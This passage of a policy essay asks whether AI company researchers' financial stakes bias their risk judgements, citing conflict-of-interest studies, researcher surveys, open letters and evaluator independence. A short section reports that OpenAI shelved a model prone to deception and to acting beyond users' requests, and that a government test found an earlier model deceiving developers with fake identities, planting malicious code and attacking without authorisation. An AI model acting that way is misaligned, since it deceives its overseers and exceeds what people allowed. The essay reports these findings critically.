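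The two groups disagreed about the facts. Among the laboratory staff, 70.2 percent thought a threshold most likely, compared with 47.7 percent of the Union's members. But excluding those who answered "don't know", 53.1 percent of the laboratory staff and 50.2 percent of the Union's members chose a more cautious assumption for the standard than the one they believed. Fewer than 1 percent of either group chose a less cautious one. The laboratory staff still chose looser standards overall because they started from a lower estimate.

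If AI researchers resemble these scientists, insiders and outsiders might disagree mainly about how large the danger is, and shared evidence could bring them closer than the model of personal cut-offs suggests. But the survey may understate the caution of the Union's members, because a scientist who already believed the most alarming possibility had no stricter one to choose. The comparison is also limited because the laboratory staff had no large financial stake in the answer. Barke and colleagues attribute such differences between organisations to a mixture of selection, peer influence and perhaps the organisations' own interests, which a survey taken at one moment cannot separate.

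### Experiments that assign the stake

Experimenters can rule out selection by assigning stakes at random. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues did this in the 1990s with a mock lawsuit over a road accident. One person played the plaintiff and another the defendant, both read the same case file, and both could earn money by accurately predicting what a judge would award. Plaintiffs still predicted higher awards than defendants did, and also thought higher awards were fair. When people learned their side only after reading the file, the two sides' predictions were closer and they settled more often. The stake seems to have influenced how people interpreted the evidence as they read it.

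Company researchers read nearly all the evidence about their employer's models after joining the company, which may bias how they interpret it. People might avoid some of this bias, whoever employs them, by agreeing on how to interpret a test before they see the results.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave five ambiguous cases to 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms. Nine later withdrew their answers. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they worked for an outsider thinking of investing in it. Those assigned to the company approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those assigned to the investor. The difference is small, but nobody was paying these auditors to favour anyone, and they had reason to be on their guard. They had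 recently moved from Arthur Andersen, which closed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form mentioned auditor independence and bias.

In a second experiment, Moore and colleagues put 112 members of the public in groups of four, each made up of a buyer and a seller of an imaginary company and an adviser to each. After advising their clients, the advisers valued the company in private and earned a $3 bonus if they came within $3 million of an expert panel's estimate of $14 million. The sellers' advisers valued it at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers estimated that their role had lowered their valuation by $0.13 million, but their average valuation was $4.2 million below the experts' estimate.

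Moore and colleagues had expected advisers with more money at stake to be more biased. They paid some a fixed fee, gave others a share of their client's gains, and told a third group that the client could reward them with future business. The payment scheme made no significant difference to the private valuations. A third experiment with another 112 people varied how well adviser and client knew each other, and this made no significant difference either. Each experiment split 56 advisers among three conditions, so both could easily have missed a moderate effect. But even the advisers on a fixed fee, who gained nothing from a high or low price, favoured their client's side.

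If merely being on a side is enough to bias people, as in these experiments, an AI company could remove every employee's equity and still have employees who underestimate the danger. An outsider who identifies strongly with the companies' critics might be biased the other way. The experiments lasted perhaps an hour, though, and the effect of a few dollars is a poor guide to the effect of the $44 million that the average Anthropic employee holds.

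Much larger sums were at stake in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants. About half the plants kept the old system, in which each plant chose and paid its auditor. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

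- They assigned the auditor at random.
- They paid a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a fifth of the measurements, unannounced.
- From the second year, they paid auditors more for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particles in the air. When the engineers measured the same plants, 59 percent of the readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a pollutant was within the limit when the plant was not paying them. This nearly rules out the possibility that reports differed because more honest firms worked under the new system, although a firm with several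 teams could have sent its more honest people to one group of plants.

The Gujarat audits are the strongest evidence that money changes what experts report, but they reveal little about what experts believe. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 to carry out properly at a typical textile factory. Many auditors had evidently not taken all the measurements, and an auditor who invents a number knows they have done so. The cause was mostly commercial pressure, and motivated reasoning is not needed to explain it. In the second experiment by Moore and colleagues, payment similarly influenced the advice people gave openly more than their private valuations.

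The auditors were also outsiders who worked for separate firms. The regulator certified them and could strike them off for false reports, but they misled it anyway because the plants chose and paid them. A third-party evaluator of AI models who depends on developers for fees or access could be in a similar position. Cotra's argument depends on who controls a scientist's income, and their employer is only a rough guide to that.

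Duflo and colleagues could not tell which of the four changes mattered most, because they introduced them together. But the readings that auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began. Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. A few very dirty plants account for much of this fall, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The plants furthest above the limit, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties, cut pollution the most. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Honest reporting seems to have reduced pollution only where the regulator was ready to punish high readings.

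### Drug studies and advisory votes

Drug research has the longest record of sponsors paying for evidence about their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed research that compared sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The review, done for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, covered 75 papers, according to Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*. Studies paid for by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37).

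Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several ways sponsors can bias a trial: the framing of the question, the design and conduct of the study, the analysis, selective reporting of good results, and "spin" in the conclusions. Sponsors can also apply direct pressure. Devji and Busse (2017), in *Cochrane in CORR®: Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, noted that sponsors commonly sign publication agreements that limit the independence of academic authors, who would count as outsiders in most discussions of conflict of interest.

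Lundh and colleagues found direct evidence of spin. Data from six papers showed that sponsored studies were less likely than others to have conclusions that matched their results, with a ratio of 0.83. An attentive reader can catch this because the studies include the results. The cause of the difference in outcomes is harder to detect. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checks for bias in a study's methods could not explain it. A well-run trial can still make a drug look better than it is, for example by comparing it with a weak alternative. This matters for Cotra's remedy because, if an AI company publishes every detail of a safety test, outsiders can check whether the results support the conclusion, but they may not realise that the company chose an easy test or never ran a harder one.

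The review compares studies as they happened, so it cannot prove that sponsorship caused the better results. Companies may pay mainly for trials of drugs they already expect to work, in which case some of the difference would reflect how well the drugs work. The review also gives no reliable figure for how much sponsors exaggerate a drug's benefits. Global Family Doctor notes that 19 papers reported on the size of the effect, but in such different ways that the reviewers could not combine the results.

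Votes on expert committees are a better parallel to writing a standard. The US Food and Drug Administration asks panels of outside experts whether to approve a drug, and it has allowed some experts with financial ties to drug companies to take part. In a 2014 article, Genevieve Pham-Kanter, a health policy researcher, analysed about fifteen years of these votes. Members whose only ties were to the company that made the drug were more likely to vote for approval than members with no ties. Members who also had ties to its competitors were not noticeably more favourable than members with no ties.

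One explanation is that an expert who works with several companies gains little by favouring one of them. Another is that companies compete for the most respected experts, who have less need to please anyone. Pham-Kanter's records don't show whether either explanation is right, and the result could also arise because companies tend to hire advisers who already like their products. But the pattern fits Cotra's earlier suggestion that researchers at rival companies are well placed to call out a developer that breaks the rules.

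The finding should not be extended to rules for the whole industry. An adviser with ties to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic might judge a single model fairly, because what helps one company may hurt the others. But a rule that slowed all three companies would go against the adviser's interests in all of them.

### A danger nobody has seen and everybody shares

In Gujarat, an engineer could return to the same chimney about ten days after the auditor and measure again. Doctors can repeat a drug trial. Nobody can check an estimate of the chance of losing control of AI this way, because such a loss of control has never happened, so nobody can pay evaluators for accuracy as Duflo and colleagues did. Bias is therefore likely to affect these estimates more. According to *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, worldviews and values influence scientists' judgements of risk most when they are working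 at the limits of their expertise.

The same uncertainty also lets other differences between people affect their judgements. Slovic and colleagues showed the British toxicologists a summary of four rodent experiments on one chemical and asked how strong the evidence of cancer was in each. Only 8 of the 312 gave the same four answers as the majority of an official expert panel, even though they all had the same data and their field has settled test methods. If AI safety specialists vary as much, the differences within each group could be larger than any gap between company researchers and outsiders. Which individuals set the standards would then matter more than who employs them.

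The other large difference is that a loss of control over AI could kill the person who underestimated the risk. An auditor who approves false accounts does not lose his own savings, and a committee member who votes for a bad drug will probably never take it. Toxicologists are more exposed to the risks they judge, since they drink the same water as everyone else, and the surveys still found that their judgements differed by employer. But the danger to any one toxicologist was tiny. None of these studies shows how people's judgement changes when a mistake could kill them.

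Fear of death would probably make a person more careful if they alone decided whether to launch a dangerous system. Most company researchers don't have that power, so they gain little personally from judging the risk accurately, even though the danger is enormous. If one engineer among thousands correctly concludes that the risk is 10 percent rather than 1 percent, the risk stays the same, and the engineer is left with a painful belief and perhaps a reason to leave a very well-paid job. A seat on a committee that writes a binding standard would change this, because one member's judgement could affect whether everyone survives. Company researchers might judge risk more clearly there than in their daily work.

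Past choices may have the opposite effect. Moore and colleagues point out that when people notice a conflict between what they have done and what they believe, they usually change the belief, because they can't change the past. Someone who has spent five years building systems that might kill their children has a strong motive to conclude that the systems are safe. Moore and colleagues also argue that immediate and certain influences sway judgement more than distant and uncertain penalties. By that argument, the shares an employee will soon receive would sway their judgement more than a possible catastrophe.

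In these older fields it was also obvious which answer suited the employer. A chemical company gains when people think its products are harmless, and a factory gains from a low pollution reading. An AI company may gain from alarm as well as from reassurance, because a model powerful enough to be dangerous can also be sold, and because strict rules can burden smaller rivals. Amodei, who holds a stake of about $19.9 billion, gives frightening estimates of what AI agents could soon do. His stake might have made him calmer, more alarmed, or neither, and the studies of chemicals, audits and drugs give no reliable way to tell which.

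## Whether AI researchers' views follow their employers

Toxicologists at chemical companies saw less danger in chemicals than toxicologists at universities did. In surveys of AI researchers, however, those in industry and those in academia have given almost the same estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. This counts against Cotra's second premise, that stakes shape judgements about risk. But "industry" in these surveys covers far more than the few companies she has in mind, and people who give the same estimate can still want very different rules.

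### Estimates of the danger

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. Respondents were asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5 percent in both academia and industry. On a separate question, about the long-run effects of AI that can do every task better than people, both groups also gave a median of 5 percent to an extremely bad outcome. Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful about good outcomes, with medians of 12.75 percent for an extremely good outcome and 30 percent for one that was good on balance, compared with 10 and 25 percent among academics.

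Two groups can have the same median and still differ considerably. The middle half of all the answers on extinction spanned 19 percentage points. People also tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so both medians could be 5 percent even if one group were noticeably more worried. The wording of the question affected the median more than the respondent's employer did. When Grace and colleagues asked other respondents for the chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction, the median was 10 percent, even though losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction.

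How much people had thought about the subject also mattered more. Those who had thought about it a lot gave a median of 9 percent for extinction, and those who had thought about it little gave 5 percent. Grace and colleagues warn that people who are worried may think about the subject more. They also report a much wider gap for an extremely bad outcome, with 71 percent of those who had thought a lot and 34 percent of those who had thought little giving it more than a 10 percent chance. That can't be right, because elsewhere the paper reports a median of 5 percent for both groups on the same outcome.

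Only 15 percent of the people contacted took part, despite the offer of $50. Open Philanthropy, Cotra's former employer, paid for the survey. The low response rate and the source of funding might each have affected the overall level of worry, but neither would obviously hide a difference between academia and industry.

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Existential risk was the main worry of 3.4 percent, and the share was about the same in academia and industry. Another 4 percent named alignment and control. Malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent) and misinformation (8.8 percent) were all more common worries.

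These figures don't contradict the 5 percent median, since a person can think extinction fairly likely and still worry most about fraud or unemployment. But they are relevant to Cotra's fifth premise, that outsiders would push standards in a common direction. On a panel of 20 outside scientists drawn at random from people like these, only one or two would have loss of control or extinction as their main concern. The others might want strict rules about something else.

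Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, treated AI safety researchers as a separate group, which the two larger surveys did not. He asked 111 experts how much they agreed with a series of statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the statements, AGI (artificial general intelligence) meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table shows the average answers to four of the statements.

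| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Industry researchers were a little more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, as Cotra would expect. But they were less likely to think AGI is too distant to worry about or to call safety work a waste of time. None of these differences means much, because the published averages fit a sample of only 14 people from industry, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of 0.3 points with so few.

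The gap between safety researchers and everybody else is much larger. On whether the risks are overstated, it is 1.7 points, too large to attribute to chance even though only seven safety researchers seem to have answered, judging by the averages. Most of them came from a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety, which also funded the study, and people presumably apply to it because they are already worried. Still, what researchers work on seems to predict their view of the danger far better than who employs them, and safety researchers work both inside and outside the companies.

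The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025, regularly surveys academic computer scientists, AI company staff, economists and policy specialists. It also surveys superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Its first report, in November 2025, found no systematic differences between the four groups of experts. Where the experts and the superforecasters disagreed, the experts tended to expect faster progress. However, most of the panel's early questions were about how quickly AI would advance and spread, and a researcher can expect rapid progress and still think it safe.

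An earlier tournament run by some of the same people did cover extinction. In 2022, the median AI specialist gave AI a 3 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 percent. Few superforecasters have any stake in an AI company, so on Cotra's reasoning they have little motive to play down the danger, yet their median estimate was about one-eighth of the specialists'.

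### Why equal estimates are weak evidence

Grace and colleagues' industry group was broader than the company researchers in Cotra's argument. It could include anyone employed by a business who had published in qualifying venues, such as an engineer who improves image recognition for a carmaker or a statistician at a bank. These people hold no shares in Anthropic or OpenAI, and a year's delay in frontier AI might cost them nothing. Respondents also answered in 2023, before the rise in valuations that made many company researchers rich. The survey is therefore decent evidence that working in industry does not by itself lower people's estimates, but it can't show how a $44 million stake affects them.

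Survey results also depend on how specific the questions are. In Britain, toxicologists in industry were more sceptical than academics only about animal tests that had found cancer, so a general question about animal testing would have missed the difference. The equivalent for AI would be to give company researchers and outsiders the same safety test results, half reassuring and half alarming, and compare how much weight each group gives the alarming ones. None of the surveys above did anything like this.

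People who agree on how dangerous AI is can still disagree about how much risk to accept. If everyone put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent, an outsider in the earlier model whose consumption would rise 5 percent would still refuse the gamble, and an employee whose consumption would triple would still take it. This disagreement would not show up in a survey of risk estimates.

Equal medians are therefore to be expected if money raised people's cut-offs without changing their estimates. Industry researchers are also slightly more optimistic, which fits this explanation, but only weakly, because expecting larger benefits also raises a person's cut-off.

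### Views on speed and on rules

Questions about the speed of AI progress are closer to questions about where to set cut-offs. Grace and colleagues asked respondents what rate of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. Respondents were told to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so they didn't have to fear losing a race, and the question resembled one about a common rule. About 35 percent wanted slower progress, 27 percent wanted the current speed and 38 percent wanted faster progress. The published comparison of academia and industry does not cover this question, but the sample included many academics and as a whole leaned slightly towards more speed.

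This counts against the fifth premise. A broad group of AI researchers, few of whom can have had large stakes in the leading companies, showed no general wish to slow down. But they answered almost three years before agents broke into Hugging Face, and some may have changed their minds since. Many of those who wanted more speed must also have wanted more attention to safety, because 70 percent of respondents to a separate question thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority than it then did.

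Field also asked when people should build AGI. Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon". Industry researchers were more divided, and about 36 percent favoured rapid development. In a group of 14 that would be five people, so the figure is very weak evidence. Field found little consensus within or between the groups.

In the best survey on actual safety practices, company respondents agreed more strongly overall with the proposed practices than academics or people from civil society did, which is not what one would expect from Cotra's argument. The groups did not differ clearly on any single practice, however. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research nonprofit, ran the survey in 2023. It invited 92 experts from leading AI companies, universities and civil society to judge 50 statements about what those companies should do, and 51 replied. On average they agreed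 with every statement, and 98 percent supported independent audits of models and tests for dangerous capabilities.

Agreeing was easy in that survey, because respondents could endorse pausing development after finding a dangerous capability without saying how dangerous it would have to be or how long the pause should last. Company staff were also judging practices that their employers had in some cases already adopted, and they may have liked the idea of making competitors adopt them too. The organisers chose whom to invite, and people who accept an invitation to discuss AI governance probably care about it more than their colleagues do. Even so, the survey does not support the idea that company researchers resist safety rules more than outside scientists do. If the groups differ, they probably differ over thresholds and delays, which the survey did not cover.

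### What company researchers have asked for

Public statements by company researchers are more direct evidence of their views than most of the surveys, but the signatories are a self-selected few. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement, kept gaining signatures after publication, and Deseret News (2026) counted 1,376 in August. Anthropic and OpenAI alone now employ about 9,300 people, so the signatories would make up only about 15 percent of the two companies' combined staff even if they all worked there. Many of the other employees aren't researchers, and some may never have considered signing, so the lack of a signature is weak evidence of what they want.

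The signatories all asked for tools to control the pace of AI development, but they also wanted different things and might not choose the same pace. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment on the statement that the world must coordinate to slow the race down. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, supported the statement as a way to establish that coordination might become necessary, and wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves. Christian Ryan of Anthropic cared partly about American support for the effort, which he called essential to the liberties of the free world.

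Deseret News described the statement as a call to slow down until humans can make sure they control the models, but the statement's text is weaker than that. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and told Fortune (2026), "They don't want a pause."

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, so signing probably carried little risk for most of the employees who did. Yet at least a quarter signed anonymously, which suggests that some expected trouble at work or elsewhere. Self-interest could also explain many of the signatures, as in the payoff table for two rival companies. The statement shows that many company researchers would welcome a common restraint, but not how strict they would make it.

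Some senior staff have gone further. In September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted him alongside Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who called a loss of control "entirely possible if we do not act". OpenAI's chief scientist would be unlikely to give such a warning if large stakes reliably made people play down the danger, although his phrase "for much longer" leaves room for a good deal more scaling.

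OpenAI's decision to cancel the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence than any letter, because the company acted alone and against its own commercial interest. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was unusually prone to deception and willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI announced the decision the day before its annual event for developers, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

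In the payoff table, holding a model back is the move a company should avoid, since it gives ground to rivals who have promised nothing in return. OpenAI did it anyway, so company researchers can win an argument for caution even when it puts their employer at a disadvantage. But OpenAI also had selfish reasons. Customers don't want a product that deceives them, and after the summer's break-ins another incident could have hurt the company far more than a missed launch. The loss was also limited, because OpenAI intends to build later versions on the same underlying model.

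The decision also does not show how much risk OpenAI's researchers would accept. On the day of the cancellation, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published a report on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. In simulations, the model created fake identities to deceive developers, slipped malicious code into public software projects, and made unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. A group that accepted less risk might have wanted to withdraw GPT-6 Astra as well. Jackson, a journalist, agreed with the cancellation but still thought it reckless to leave such decisions to a company whose rivals have a strong incentive to exploit a delay.

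### What people say when they leave

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that humanity may not survive the arrival of AI systems smarter than any person, and that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a similar warning. Both left within three months of the company's stock market listing. Employees who leave normally lose shares they have not yet earned, so each probably gave up a good deal of money.

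Benton's account fits a selection effect better than the idea that such resignations free people from the influence of their stakes. He doesn't describe changing his mind about the danger after he left. He wrote that many of his former colleagues are terrified by the systems they are building. His former manager, Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10 percent, at least twice the median in the 2023 survey. Hubinger has worked on the problem for almost a decade, since long before there was money in it.

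Coxon told Time magazine that such people stayed in their jobs out of a kind of resignation. They had accepted that the race would go on and that the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. Benton likewise describes employees who fear that if their company stops, less conscientious people will take its place. Someone in that position might behave at work exactly like a person who thinks the risk is small, but if they could set a rule for everyone, they might write a much stricter one than their conduct suggests.

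Benton's demands are fairly moderate. He thinks merely holding progress at today's pace could be a win. He wants companies to disclose more about their capabilities, report incidents and near-misses, meet minimum standards for their safety plans, and let independent assessors check that they meet them. Many people still at the companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, have asked for similar measures.

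### What outside scientists have asked for

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal and one of the founders of modern AI, urged safety-minded staff to leave the companies. His essay, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), also offers an outside scientist's evidence on whether researchers' views follow their employers. Bengio admits that heSpent years playing down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the possibility that his life's work might do harm. He calls this a "trap of motivated reasoning". He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would fix it in time. He changed course only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

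Bengio was a university professor throughout those years. He had students, a reputation and a field he loved, and these were enough to bias him without a large shareholding. His admission supports the idea that a personal stake can distort an estimate of risk, but it also suggests that such a stake need not come from working at a company. A professor who has spent twenty years on neural networks may find it as hard as an OpenAI engineer does to believe that they are dangerous. However, Bengio may misremember his motives, and because he now campaigns against the companies, he may judge his younger self too harshly.

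Bengio now writes that no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable, which amounts to a cut-off of zero. But he also reports that Altman and Amodei gave speeches very like his own at the UN Security Council. He thinks they differ from him in conduct, because the chief executives have warned about the danger for years and have not done enough about it. Public statements are therefore a poor way to compare cut-offs, since anyone can say that no risk is acceptable. A better test is whether someone would accept a specific delay to reduce a specific risk. Bengio now has something at stake too. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safe AI and to which Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million, and he wants company researchers to join efforts like it.

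The largest recent appeal by outside scientists is an open letter of 13 October 2026, signed by about 400 researchers from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field. They wanted an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a register of serious incidents (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). Developers would at first have to isolate such models from outside networks, under independent oversight. The signatories considered voluntary commitments inadequate. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter, told the news site BetaKit that its drafters had consulted people in both AI and computer security (Riehl, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026). A month earlier,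 more than 100 AI experts had signed another letter calling for independent oversight of the leading companies (Vennavally-Rao, *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*, 2026).

The outsiders' October letter is about keeping dangerous models contained, and *Pacing the Frontier* is about the pace of the whole frontier, so comparing them doesn't clearly show that outsiders are stricter than employees. The outsiders asked for more enforcement and for public records of failures, while the employees asked only for tools that governments might use later. But a company could follow every containment rule in the October letter and still train larger models as fast as before, although isolation would slow some of its testing. The October letter also came after the summer's worst disclosures, and most of the employees had signed before them.

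Some outsiders have made stricter demands than anything in *Pacing the Frontier*. An October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Five Nobel laureates signed, according to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Religious leaders and politicians also signed, so the statement doesn't reflect scientists' views alone. It still supports Cotra's fifth premise for the part of the research community that signs such statements.

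Other outside researchers disagree with the whole approach. *AI As a Normal Technology*, for example, is the work of university researchers who reject it. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the October letter and has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. He is hard to classify as a company or outside researcher because he long held both a senior job at Meta and a professorship at New York University. The three prize-winners have between them worked at companies and universities for decades, and their views on the danger don't follow their employment in any obvious way. Hinton, for example, spent ten years working for Google and is now among the most worried.

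### A bill that divided both groups

California's SB 1047 is the closest thing to a test of how company researchers and outsiders respond to the same concrete proposal. The state legislature passed the bill in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and undergo yearly independent audits. The state could have sued developers over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, and a narrower law, SB 53, followed in 2025.

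Researchers' views on the bill often did not follow their employers. More than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter supporting it, although OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. After amendments, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Academics were also divided. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, supported the bill, but Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI researcher at Stanford, argued publicly against it, and researchers at the University of California and Caltech wrote open letters opposing it.

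The academic opponents also had a stake in the bill. University groups can't afford to train the largest models, so they depend on companies to release model weights. Li argued that the bill's shutdown requirement would discourage such releases, because a company can't shut down copies it no longer controls. Supporters replied that amendments had already limited the requirement to copies in the developer's hands. Li had also recently co-founded a start-up with money from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that campaigned against the bill. Her objection could be right regardless of her interests, but it shows that outside scientists can lose from a safety rule in ways that Cotra's argument leaves out. A rule on how companies test their internal models might have met far less academic resistance.

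The letters show little more than that both groups were divided. Nobody polled all the researchers at OpenAI or all the computer scientists at Berkeley, so we don't know whether 20 or 80 percent of either group supported the bill. Some of the signatories on the company side had already left their companies. People also had views about lawsuits and about California regulating a global industry, which would matter less in a debate over a technical standard. The split over the bill is therefore good evidence that outsiders don't always want stricter rules, but it reveals little about which group would be stricter on average.

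### Who joins and who leaves

Selection could hide an effect of stakes or imitate one. People who think powerful AI is decades away have little reason to join a company that expects to build it soon. Those who do join are more likely to believe the technology will be powerful, and people have to believe that before they fear it. Some, like Hubinger, joined because of the danger. Hiring may therefore raise the average estimate of risk inside the companies while money and loyalty lower it. If the two effects were about equal, surveys would find no difference between company researchers and outsiders, even though stakes had biased every employee.

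Departures of cautious employees, by contrast, widen the gap even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 company researchers want a strict standard, as do 300 of 1,000 outsiders, a gap of 10 percentage points. If 100 of the cautious employees take Bengio's advice and leave, the share falls to 11 percent inside the companies and rises to 36 percent outside, a gap of 25 points. These departures would make Cotra's prediction look much stronger without adding support for her explanation. The companies would also have lost the people most likely to argue for cancelling a release.

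Following the same people over time would separate these effects. A researcher could ask new recruits for their risk estimate and their cut-off before they start and again a year or two later, and ask the same questions of people who turned down an offer. Without such a study, the most useful evidence is about which outsiders would take part. A standards body that recruited from METR and LawZero would mostly get people who already considered the danger serious. One that drew names at random from the authors in the 2023 survey would have got slightly more people who wanted faster progress than slower progress.

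## How independent the outside scientists are

Cotra's third premise is that the outsiders who would help write a standard do not share the companies' stakes. This is only partly true of the outsiders most likely to take part. Third-party evaluators know the companies' models better than most outsiders do, and many of them have donors, former employers or friends at the companies they judge, or hope to work there. Most of these ties are worth far less than an employee's shares, but they are common, and the evaluators' own rules do not cover some of the important ones.

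### Donors who hold shares

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, received 6 percent of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32 percent from those of Anthropic employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. The donors put no restrictions on the money, and the companies gave nothing. Transluce also refuses funding that would let a funder control what it publishes.

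Transluce still has some reason to care about share prices. If Anthropic's shares lost half their value and its employees halved their gifts, Transluce would lose 16 percent of its revenue. The published figures may also understate its financial tie to developers, because the policy counts only donors who worked for a developer when they gave. It would not count an early employee who had left with valuable shares, or an outside investor.

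METR takes no donations from employees of frontier AI companies, so its financial link to them is less direct and weaker. Gyges points out that Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, paid for a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that this programme gave METR $10 million. He suspects there was an unspoken understanding that the money would end up at METR, but says he can't prove it. Even if he is right, the investors' profits reach METR only if Coefficient Giving and RAND both choose to pass them on.

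Future donations may matter more than past ones. The shares that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away are worth about $111 billion in total. If 1 percent of that went to outside work on AI safety, the field would get $1.1 billion. Even without a promise, researchers can see that such money might come, and that there will be more of it if Anthropic's shares do well. Outside safety researchers as a group may then have a stake in the company's success, while Cotra's argument depends on the opposite. On the other hand, an employee who donates to an evaluator presumably wants an honest evaluation, and might well give more to a strict evaluator than to a lenient one.

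### Past jobs and hoped-for jobs

From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. During that time, one of the evaluators was talking to Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed this when it published the assessment, according to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). Joe Bak-Coleman, a scientist who studies how technology companies influence research, has written the most detailed criticism of the evaluators' claims to independence.

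The earlier formula for risk cut-offs can roughly show how much a hoped-for job could matter. The outsider whose consumption would rise by 5 percent had a cut-off of about 0.8 percent. Suppose this person also has a one-in-ten chance of joining a company and tripling their consumption instead. With log utility, U rises from 0.049 to 0.154, and the cut-off rises to 2.5 percent, the same as for the employee who put 90 percent of the weight on society's gain. So an evaluator who owns no shares could want much the same safety-speed trade-off as a fairly public-spirited company researcher, because they might join a company. The inputs are again illustrative, and someone who joins Anthropic now that its shares are trading may gain much less than the early staff did.

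Past jobs are harder to interpret. Bak-Coleman names Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered OpenAI among other companies. He also names Luke Hewitt, who advised OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people. OpenAI credits Hewitt as a contributor to its safety document for GPT-4o, and he later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the model. A former employee may still own shares and have friends at the company, or may have left in anger. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic for METR, seems unlikely to judge Anthropic leniently.

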